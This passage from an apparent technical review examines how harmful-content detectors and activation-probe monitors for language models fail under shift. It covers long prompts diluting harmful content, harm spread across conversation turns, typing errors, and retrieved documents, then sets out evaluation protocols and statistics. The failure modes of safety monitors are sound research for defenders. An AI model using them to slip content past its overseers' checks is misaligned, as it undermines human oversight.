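The maximum probes caught nearly every long harmful request but raised far more false alarms, which may be partly because their thresholds came from short prompts. The window probe was a better compromise, but it would still raise about 13 false alarms for each correct flag if one long prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training chips' memory. The window probe gave most of the benefit without training on long prompts. It may do somewhat worse than 3% on other kinds of long prompt, because the researchers chose its design partly based on its test results.

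Taking a maximum over windows helped much less with harmful multi-turn conversations. Their harmful purpose emerges over several turns, so there may be no ten-token window that contains it, and only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were conversations of this kind. Another design, based on a moving average, missed 5% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

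### Length, product and typing errors in other detectors

Safety classifiers that are language models also miss more harmful content in long texts. Chen and colleagues inserted short harmful passages into harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifier configurations. As the texts grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, average recall fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts judged safe hardly changed. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

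The researchers also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Recall fell from 85% to 68% with these copies, compared with 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Dilution therefore caused most of the loss, but length also had an effect. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one raised the average performance of six classifiers by 22%.

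Length can also change the activations themselves. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, all short. For harmful content, its AUC was 0.74 on short prompts and 0.55 on prompts over 1,000 tokens. Using longer examples raised the AUC on the long prompts to 0.72, and scoring the prompt every 256 tokens as well raised it to 0.83.

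On a second task, recognising answers that a source passage doesn't support, AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.556, and longer reference examples raised it only to 0.607. Length may not be the whole cause. The short reference examples came from one data set and the long ones from two others, so longer test items probably also differed in source. The activations of medium-length items also differed more from those of the short examples than the activations of long items did, which length alone would not explain.

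Some products add retrieved documents to each request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reports that adding harmless Wikipedia documents made classifiers more likely to label requests "safe". The classifiers raised fewer false alarms on safe requests but missed more unsafe ones, so a classifier tested without documents could miss more misuse in a search product than it did in testing.

Conversations written by a language model can be too easy a test for a classifier. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), existing classifiers had AUCs of about 1 on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard still had an AUC of 0.997, but Llama Guard 3's fell to 0.695.

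Small differences between evaluation and deployment can matter too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that ordinary typing errors disrupt probes that use the activation of a single token, and cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typing or grammatical errors. The disruption fades within a few tokens, so using a slightly later token fixes the problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes across batch sizes and levels of numerical precision, and found that these changes were harmless when the input was fixed. When the model was generating text, however, the same changes could alter the text and therefore the probe's output.

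### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses a cheap detector for most traffic and an expensive one for the rest. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the higher one are flagged, and the rest go to a language model. Sending fewer than 10% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using Flash for every request, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because most of the error bars overlapped and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data.

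A cascade misses any harmful request that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, because that request never reaches the language model. Suppose the language model catches 94% of the long harmful requests it receives. If the probe forwards 97% of all long harmful requests, the cascade catches 0.97 × 0.94 = 91% of them. If the probe forwards only 12%, as an attention probe might, the cascade catches 11%.

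False alarms matter less at the first stage of a cascade, where they lead to a second check instead of a wrongly refused request. This may explain why moving-average probes have performed better in cascades than alone. Anthropic reported in 2025 that using one as the first stage cut costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. In the Gemini study, a similar probe used alone flagged 14% of long harmless prompts.

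Anthropic has since tested a cascade on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system requires about 1% extra computation. An intermediate version used a small language model as its first stage, and that stage accounted for about 77% of the system's computation.

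The new system flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow deployment, which runs a detector on live data without acting on its output. The original system had refused 0.38%. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the new system's false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, however, because nobody knows how much misuse went unflagged.

The second stage can also be less reliable on long inputs. *Classifier context rot* (2026) found that leading language models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

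### Probes on new data and new models

How well a probe transfers depends partly on its target. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds:

| Target | AUC on other kinds, synthetic data | AUC on other kinds, existing data sets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
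| Replies harmful to a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Training on 7 to 17 examples of the right kind of conversation was typically enough for half of the possible improvement. A developer who knows which kinds are missing can therefore improve the classifier with a few examples of each. This matters most for targets like instruction-following, where one kind of conversation is a poor substitute for another.

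A probe can also keep an advantage over a simpler detector without retraining. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used prompts that paired eight names with tasks, added irrelevant text and asked for one person's task. A probe predicted the correct task from the model's activations, and the detector treated disagreement with the model's answer as a sign of error. Across six models, the detector's AUC averaged 0.12 above that of the model's own confidence. With the probe frozen, the advantage was still 0.10 when the researchers changed the vocabulary or the style or amount of irrelevant text. When they combined two changes, the advantage stayed positive for five models, but on the sixth the detector did worse than the model's confidence by 0.08 to 0.15.

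This is encouraging, but the task was artificial and had one-word answers. The results are also differences between two detectors, so they would stay positive even if both became less accurate.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes reusable across models. They gave each probe a description of the prompt based on how similar its activations were to those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Different models can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUC advantage over guessing.

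The anchors helped less when the data changed. For predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem, anchored probes had an AUC of 0.75 on a new data set, against 0.63 for ordinary ones. For safety monitoring, the two kinds scored about the same, at 0.779 and 0.783. Both scores were well below the 0.93 that ordinary safety probes averaged when trained and tested on the same data set.

Some new model families were harder still. On one safety data set, the AUC on replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was only 0.58, although this estimate is very uncertain because few of those replies were unsafe. Bakker and Louizos leave long and multi-turn inputs, on which the Gemini probes did badly, to future work.

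## How should a robustness test be designed?

The Gemini probes failed on long prompts, and a test set of short prompts would not have revealed this failure. A robustness test has to include the kinds of variation that will occur in deployment, so designing one starts with describing how the detector will be used.

### A protocol in eight steps

1. Write the deployment claim: which items the detector will judge, where and when, how common the target will be, what happens to a flagged item, and which error rates are acceptable.
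2. Record the author, source, topic, platform, date and region of every item.
3. Set aside a final test set and leave it alone until step 8.
4. Freeze the training procedure, including the rule for choosing the threshold.
5. Hold out one whole topic, platform or region at a time, and separately the latest period. Train and set the threshold on the rest, then test on the part held out.
6. Hold out several of these together, such as a new platform in the latest period.
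7. For each held-out setting, train an in-domain control on that setting's own data.
8. Train the detector that will go live, freeze it and its threshold, and run it once on the final set.

For step 1, the operator of a hate-speech filter might write: "From January to June 2027, the filter will score public English and Spanish posts on our forum and our video site, where 0.2% to 1% of posts are hateful. Flagged posts go to moderators. On each site, recall will be at least 75% and the false-positive rate at most 0.5%." At those limits, precision would be between 23% and 60%, depending on the share of posts that are hateful. The operator can therefore ask before testing whether moderators could cope with the lower figure, which means about three false alarms per correct flag. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) also starts with the task and how serious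 each kind of error is, because they determine the metric and the threshold.

The records in step 2 limit every later step. A developer can't hold out the latest period if the items have no dates. Labels can also be too coarse. *OT on the Map* (2026) uses satellite images that are normally grouped by continent, and groups them by country instead because places within a continent vary so much. It also uses only images from 2016 and 2017, so that differences between countries aren't confused with changes over time. But it keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, which leaves out the places where a shortage of data is most likely to cause problems.

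The final test set should come from the latest period and include at least one platform absent from the rest of the data. It stops being useful once anyone bases decisions on it. Dhar and colleagues list repeated use of development and test sets as a known cause of overfitting, and separate tuning data as one remedy.

In step 4, each held-out test needs a newly trained detector, so only the procedure, including any preprocessing, can stay fixed. In step 8, the detector itself is fixed, and the test measures the actual system.

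Step 6 uses up data quickly. Suppose 12,000 hateful posts are spread evenly over five platforms, six topics and four quarters. Holding out one platform leaves 9,600 posts for training and 2,400 for testing. Holding out a platform, a topic and the last quarter together leaves 4/5 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 50% of the posts for training and only 100 for testing. The developer must discard the other 5,900, because each shares a platform, topic or quarter with the test posts. The smaller training set alone may lower recall. To measure that effect, the developer can train on 6,000 randomly chosen posts and test on others from the same mix of platforms, topics and quarters.

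The combined tests are still worth running, because shifts can make each other worse. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, includes a task of recognising land use in satellite images. Accuracy differed between regions only when the test images were also newer than the training images. A developer who tested regions and years separately would have missed this difference.

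Each held-out period or setting also needs its own score. In an example from StatLect, a model that forecasts inflation explained an average of 60% of the variation on random folds and 38% on five consecutive blocks of time. It explained between 55% and 68% on four of the blocks, but did worse than a constant forecast on the earliest one.

### Telling a harder setting from a failure to transfer

Recall can fall on a new platform because hateful posts there are harder for any detector to recognise, or because what the detector learned elsewhere doesn't apply. Comparing recall across every combination of training and test settings separates these causes. The recall figures below are invented. Every row uses the same number of training posts, and the threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% on each test platform.

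| Trained on | Forum | Video comments | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 85% | 62% | 60% |
| Video comments | 74% | 64% | 58% |
| Chat | 63% | 55% | 83% |
| Equal mix of all three | 83% | 63% | 81% |

The detector trained on the forum loses 23 points on video comments and 25 on chat. The in-domain controls are on the diagonal. A detector trained on video comments finds only 64% of the hateful ones, so 21 of the 23 points reflect a harder setting. On chat the control reaches 83%, so 23 of the 25 points come from a failure to transfer. Adding chat posts to the training data should fix most of the loss on chat, as the results in the mixed row confirm. For video comments, the developer may need better labels or more context, such as the video itself.

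A second matrix with the frozen threshold would add the errors that come from a misplaced threshold.

Developers often compare the score on the new setting with the score on held-out data from the old one. *WILDS* argues that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift. In its example, a model that finds wheat heads in photographs is trained on fields in Europe and tested on fields in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads there are harder to find, and accuracy would be lower even for a model trained on those fields. The control must therefore be scored on the new setting.

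The comparison detector, which is trained on the new setting, also needs as much training data as the original detector. With less, its recall will be too low, and the original detector's failure to transfer will be mistaken for a harder setting. Few developers have that much new data, so *WILDS* often replaces part of the original training data with examples from the new setting. For wheat, a model trained on this mixture reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for a model trained without the new fields, so most of that gap was a failure to transfer.

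Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained such controls for models that combine several kinds of input. These are accuracies for ordinary training, without any special method for coping with shift:

| Task | Setting held out | Trained on the other settings | In-domain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | Kitchen 1 | 57.5% | 60.2% |
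| | Kitchen 2 | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| | Kitchen 3 | 60.7% | 76.8% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | Cartoons | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | Operating condition 1 | 42.3% | 99.8% |

The last column shows that kitchen 1 is hard for any of these models, while the models for kitchens 2 and 3 lose 15 or 16 points because they were not trained there. Without that column, the three kitchens would look alike. The cartoons and the motor condition are clear failures to transfer.

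A low control score may also be due to noisy labels or data. *WILDS* tests models that predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely by race and location, and training specifically on the worst-scoring groups did not help. Those groups made up more than 90% of the stops, so a lack of data was not the cause. *WILDS* suggests that biased policing had made the records for these groups noisier.

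### Intervals that resample whole groups

An interval that treats posts by the same author as independent will be too narrow, because a detector that misses one is likely to miss others. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole authors instead:

1. From the 50 authors in a test set, draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the posts by each drawn author and compute recall.
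3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalls form the interval.

If each author wrote m hateful posts, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two posts by the same author, clustering multiplies the variance of recall by about:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 posts per author and a correlation of 0.3 between posts by the same author, the variance is 6.7 times what it would be if the posts were independent, so 1,000 posts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. If measured recall is 80% on 1,000 hateful posts, the correct interval is ±6.4 points rather than the usual ±2.5.

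The groups to resample depend on the deployment claim. A claim about new authors on the same platform requires resampling authors. For a claim about new platforms, the groups are the platforms themselves, and there are rarely enough of them for a bootstrap. For example, if recall has a standard deviation of 8 points across five platforms, a bootstrap gives an interval of about ±6 points for the average recall. The t distribution, which accounts for the small number of platforms, gives ±10.

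### Why the worst of many groups looks too bad

Suppose a filter has a true recall of exactly 85% in each of twelve groups, and a test set has 100 hateful posts from each group. The standard deviation of a group's measured recall is then √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points. The lowest of twelve independent normal values is on average 1.63 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected lowest recall is:

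85 − 1.63 × 3.6 ≈ 79%

A report that named this group as a weak spot would be describing chance. The size of the effect depends on the number of hateful posts per group:

| Hateful posts per group | Expected lowest recall of twelve |
|---|---|
| 25 | 73% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

A developer can check whether a low score is more than chance by calculating how low the worst group's score would fall if all groups had the same true recall. With 100 posts in each of these twelve groups, the lowest recall would be 74% or less only about 4% of the time. A better check is to test again on new posts from the worst group, since the score will probably rise if the first result was bad luck.

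A detector can also score well by chance on a group where it is weak. If its true recall on a group is 75%, it has about a 15% chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 posts.

Medical researchers meet this problem when they hold out one hospital at a time. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports a consistent AUC across hospitals. The overall gap between predicted and actual risk varied much more, mainly because of one hospital with few patients. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* used only the 7 of 11 centres that had contributed at least 50 patients. A minimum size makes the worst score more reliable but leaves the small centres untested. The plan should therefore state the minimum, and the results should list the groups it excludes.

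Some of the gaps in *WILDS* between average accuracy and accuracy on the hardest groups are far too large to be chance. A classifier of toxic comments had an average accuracy of 92.2% but an accuracy of 56.0% on its worst subgroup. Even with 16 groups of only 100 comments each, chance would explain a gap of about five points. Chance may matter more in predicting star ratings from product reviews, where average accuracy was 71.9% and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8%. If the model were equally accurate for every reviewer and each had 75 test reviews, the tenth percentile would still fall nearly seven points below the average.

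### Predicting recall on a sixth platform

Suppose a developer has tested a filter on five platforms that it did not train on, and measured recalls of 82%, 78%, 74%, 70% and 61%. The average is 73% and the standard deviation s is 8.06 points. If the next platform comes from the same population of platforms, and recall across that population is roughly normal, a 95% prediction interval for the sixth is:

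average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 73 ± 2.776 × 8.06 × √1.2 = 73 ± 24.5

This interval runs from 48.5% to 97.5%. Here n is the number of platforms, and 2.776 is the value of t for five observations. The 1 under the square root accounts for variation between platforms, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the average. The confidence interval for the average is much narrower, from 63% to 83%, but it doesn't predict recall on any particular platform. By the same calculation, recall on the sixth platform has about an 11% chance of being below 60%.

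Labelling more posts on the same five platforms would help only a little. If each recall came from 100 hateful posts, some of the spread is sampling error, and removing it would narrow the interval to about 52% to 94%. Adding platforms would help more. With 20 platforms and the same standard deviation, the interval would be 56% to 90%. Even with unlimited platforms it would be 57% to 89%, because recall differs between platforms.

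Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, found the same pattern across far more settings. QRISK2, a cardiovascular risk score, had an average AUC of 0.83 across 364 medical practices (confidence interval 0.826 to 0.833), but the prediction interval for the AUC in a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

They also describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, tested in 12 studies. On average, the model predicted 1.02 times as many cases as occurred, close to the ideal ratio of 1. The prediction interval for a new population was 0.38 to 2.72, so the model might predict fewer than half as many cases as occur in some places and more than twice as many in others.

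### When the interval fails

The calculation assumes that the platforms are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the developer had no reason to expect a higher or lower recall on the sixth than on the others. This often fails in practice:

- If the first five platforms were the ones with easily available data, they are probably large, public and mostly in English. A private chat service in another language isn't a random draw from the same population.
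- If three of the five data sets came from one research team, with the same search terms and annotators, they count as less than three independent platforms.
- If someone chooses the new setting because the detector does badly there, as spammers may, past averages offer little protection. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies this case, in which an adversary picks the new setting, and proves lower bounds on how much data a learner then needs.

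The assumption of a normal distribution also matters, and five values are too few to check it. For figures near 100%, calculating the interval on the log-odds scale is often better because the upper limit can't exceed 100%. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* uses that scale for AUC. Calculated on the log-odds scale, the interval for the five recalls is 45% to 91%.

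A developer can also drop the normality assumption and assume only that the platforms are exchangeable. Each of the six platforms is then equally likely to have the lowest recall, so the chance that the sixth falls below 61% is one in six. To reduce the chance of a new low to 5%, the developer would need to test 19 platforms first. Few detector studies include close to that many.

### What benchmarks of natural shift have found

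Before 2020, many studies of distribution shift used artificial changes, such as added noise or recoloured digits. *WILDS* collected ten data sets in which the shift occurs naturally, for example between hospitals, camera traps or groups of reviewers. Scores fell in all ten. Accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue samples fell from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% on a new one. But the researchers had selected data sets with large drops and left out others in which a real shift did little harm. The benchmark is therefore evidence that natural shifts can be serious, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they are.

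*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, using 45,900 trained neural networks. With equally careful tuning, none of the eight specialized methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Much of the progress claimed earlier may therefore have come from comparisons with weak baselines.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ways of choosing among versions of a model before the test. With ordinary training, average accuracy on the new setting was:

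- 67.0% when they chose by the score on held-out data from the training settings
- 63.8% when they left out each training setting in turn and chose by the average score
- 68.9% when they chose by data from the test setting itself, which a developer wouldn't have

Leaving out whole settings did worse mostly because of one artificial collection of coloured digits. Without it, the first two averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. *WILDS* found that choosing a model by separate, shifted validation data worked as well as or better than choosing by data from the training settings. It suggests that the results may disagree because its data include more settings. In any case, a setting that has helped to choose the model can no longer give an unbiased estimate of the model's performance.

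The two benchmarks are old, but later work has mostly confirmed their results. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains from special methods as marginal, which is true of their sentiment task, where the best method gained one point. On motor faults, the best method raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%, still far below the control's 99.9%. The rankings also changed from task to task. The best method for kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, so success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on another.

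Fomin found that holding out a whole data set lowered the accuracy of malicious-prompt detectors by between 1 and 25 points on six data sets with official test portions. The loss also depended on the underlying language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out set, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none, although both had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting and adversarial training, changed average accuracy on held-out data sets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

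Researchers still use the *WILDS* data, for example in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), which scores satellite models on their performance in their worst region. But some older benchmarks may have become too easy for large pretrained models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the different settings in standard image benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that the images may have been in the models' pretraining data. Similarly, a held-out platform is new to a detector only if the detector's underlying language model was not trained on the posts being tested.

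### Can past settings stand in for future ones?

A robustness test can't contain next year's slang or a video generator that doesn't exist yet, so a sceptic might object that a good result may be weak evidence of how the detector will handle them. Fomin accepts part of this objection. If the held-out data sets were all collected the same way, the test will underestimate how much performance drops in deployment, and if they are unlike real traffic, it may underestimate or overestimate the drop.

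Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested the objection on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside one source as the "future", used the other four to estimate how well a model would do on it, and compared the estimate with the actual result. They repeated this for each source, with random folds and with folds that each held out a whole source. The table shows the errors in the estimated AUC, averaged over diagnoses. A positive mean error means the estimates were too high on average, and the typical error is the root mean square.

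| Model | Mean error, random folds | Mean error, sources held out | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, sources held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Holding out sources removed nearly all of the optimism for three of the four models and made the estimate slightly pessimistic for the transformer. The typical error fell in every case, but for the residual network it was still 0.137, which is large for an AUC. Past sources therefore predicted the average result on a new source well but the result on a particular new source much less reliably, as expected from the wide interval for the sixth platform.

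The study may overstate the method's performance. With only five sources, the averages are uncertain. The researchers also excluded another source because it had far fewer and much longer recordings than the others. That was reasonable for their experiment, but a hospital with unusual equipment is the kind of setting where a detector might fail.

The objection applies even more strongly to a random split, which also relies on past data and assumes the mix of items will stay the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that both kinds of test rely on assumptions that nobody can check in advance.

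A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. If a filter finds 61% of hateful posts on a platform that was new to it, the claim that it has at least 75% recall on any new platform is false. If it passes on all five platforms, the result supports the claim only for the kinds of change that the test included. The deployment claim should therefore be limited to those kinds of change and have an end date. The filter in the example would need another test for a new language, a new type of post or use after June 2027.

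## What can be estimated from unlabelled deployment data?

A platform that runs a hate-speech filter collects new posts and their scores at no extra cost, long before anyone labels a sample of them. These data show how the traffic has changed, but they cannot be used to estimate the filter's accuracy without an assumption about how the labels are related to the posts.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

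Suppose 100,000 new posts include 1,000 that are plainly hateful, and the filter catches 800 of them. Another 1,000 posts use a word that is new to the filter, and it flags none of these. If the word is harmless slang, recall is 80%. If it is a coded slur, there are 2,000 hateful posts and recall is 40%. The posts and scores are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only posts and scores will give the same estimate of recall, which must be wrong in at least one case.

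Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew the old distribution and the distribution of new inputs exactly could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift left a single possible P(y | x) for that data. Collecting more unlabelled posts gives a more precise picture of the inputs but doesn't determine which of the possible labellings is correct (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

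Even knowing that the shift is either pure covariate shift or pure label shift isn't enough, because the same unlabelled posts can fit both, as in the first section's example of a phrase that became more common.

### Reweighting old results under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, a given post deserves the same label as before. The chance e(x) that the detector is wrong about post x is therefore also unchanged. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of post x in the test data and in deployment, then:

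error in deployment = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test data, with each post weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The platform can compute it from the old labelled posts, using new posts only to estimate the weights. This method gave the corrected error of 26% in the first section.

Large weights make the estimate depend on a few posts. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted posts that would give the same precision:

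effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The table applies it to 1,000 labelled test posts when 60% of the posts in deployment are unfamiliar:

| Unfamiliar posts in the test set | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 6 | 265 |
| 10 | 60 | 28 |
| 1 | 600 | 3 |

In the last row, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the detector was right about one post. If the error on familiar posts is 5%, the estimated overall error is about 2% if the detector was right about that post and about 62% if it was wrong. If the test set had no unfamiliar posts, the weights would all be equal and the formula would give a reassuring 1,000, even though the test would contain no information about most of the traffic. An operator should also check for new posts that resemble nothing in the test set.

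The weights are hard to estimate for text because almost no post occurs twice, so the platform has to group posts by something simpler, such as topic. Garg and colleagues tried grouping items by the classifier's confidence. On a collection of online comments, some of them toxic, the accuracy estimates were off by 11 to 13 percentage points on average. This may be because the mix of comments in each confidence group can change after the shift.

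Technical faults can also break the assumption. Suppose a logging error cuts every post off after 100 characters. Reweighting would treat this as a rise in short posts and apply the old error rate for short posts, although the filter is now receiving fragments of long ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of a change. It studies cases in which the population and the data quality change together.

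### Estimating prevalence from the alert rate

Under label shift, recall R and the false-positive rate F stay the same and only the prevalence π changes. The share of posts that the detector flags, a, is then:

a = πR + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives:

π = (a − F) / (R − F)

If a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it flags 2.8% of posts, prevalence is (0.028 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2%. The platform can use this figure to calculate precision or correct the scores, as described earlier.

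The formula comes from epidemiology, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), Lipton, Wang and Smola extended the idea to any number of classes. They proved that under label shift the estimate converges on the true prevalence even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its outputs differ enough between classes. Their motivating example is a pneumonia detector that normally flags about 0.1% of patients and suddenly flags 5%.

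If recall or the false-positive rate has also changed, the estimate is wrong and the alert rate gives no sign of it. All of the following combinations produce the same 2.8% of flagged posts:

| Actual recall | Actual false-positive rate | Actual prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 3.1% |
| 45% | 1% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 0% |

If recall has halved, there is twice as much hate as the platform estimates. A rise of one percentage point in the false-positive rate has a similar effect in the other direction, making the estimate too high. In February 2020, the false-positive rate of Canale's malware detector was 0.62% instead of the intended 0.1%. If one file in 1,000 had been malicious, the formula would have given a prevalence of about 0.6%, six times the true figure.

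For rare targets, the false-positive rate matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the false-positive rate contributes more to the relative error as prevalence falls, while recall's contribution stays constant. It also warns that error rates from a convenient validation set can be wrong for live content, for example if widely viewed posts are harder to judge.

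Even when the error rates haven't changed, a calibration sample may be too small to measure them well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. It was wrong on 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper sets its estimate of the prevalence of similar pairs to zero whenever the share of pairs judged similar is below this rate. But with only three errors, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%, so a corrected prevalence of zero is weak evidence that similar pairs are absent.

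The formula also becomes unstable when R and F are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a recall of 12% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a one-point error in the alert rate would move the estimated prevalence by 50 points.

If a detector flags nothing, that result can limit how high the true fault rate is likely to be, provided the detector's recall on current faults is known. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that had a recall of about 20% for faults in conversations with transaction agents and flagged nothing in one set of live data. The paper concludes that a rate of zero can't bound the true rate without human labels, which is slightly too strong. If the judge had a 20% chance of catching each faulty conversation, no flags in 1,000 independent conversations would make a fault rate above 1.5% unlikely. But the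 paper measured recall for types of fault instead of single conversations, and the absence of flags doesn't show whether the judge would recognise the faults that now occur.

### Regularities across many models

Other methods rely on patterns observed across many models instead of explicit assumptions about the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one distribution and plotted each model's accuracy on that distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a new set of photographs collected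 in the same way.

The pattern did not hold on the tumour-detection task from *WILDS*. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had anything from about 50% to 95% on a new one, so one detector could be useless there while another with the same test score worked well. Finding the line also requires labels from the new setting.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around the need for labels. Two models agree on an item if they make the same prediction, which anyone can check without knowing the right answer. The simplest version of the method works as follows:

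1. Train several neural networks on the old data.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on old data and on new data.
3. Fit a straight line to these pairs of figures, on the stretched scale.
4. Use the same line to convert a network's old accuracy into a predicted new accuracy.

This method works when the lines for agreement and accuracy coincide, as they nearly did on the new CIFAR-10 photographs. For a network with 90% accuracy on the old data, the published accuracy line gives 80.6% on the new data and the agreement line gives 81.4%. However, the two lines matched only for neural networks, so the method is unsuitable for the decision trees in many malware detectors.

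Average thresholded confidence, introduced by Garg and colleagues, needs only one model. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old items above it equals the model's accuracy on those items. If accuracy was 90%, then 90% of the old items are above the threshold. The predicted accuracy on new data is the share of new items above the same threshold, so if 84% are above it, the predicted accuracy is 84%.

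Baek and colleagues compared these methods with simply averaging the models' confidence. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, using a refined version of the agreement method:

| Shift | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs like CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
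| Tumour images from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

In the last two rows, agreement on old data was only weakly related to agreement on new data. The method's main practical advantage is that a developer can see this without labels and doubt the prediction accordingly.

Thresholded confidence is least accurate when the deployment data contain kinds of item that were absent from training. In Garg and colleagues' tests, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of about 1 to 2 points on new photographs of familiar objects, 7 points on the online comments, and up to 18 points when the classes contained new subtypes. The method can't detect errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the filter wrongly labels posts with a new slur as harmless with high confidence, those posts will raise the predicted accuracy.

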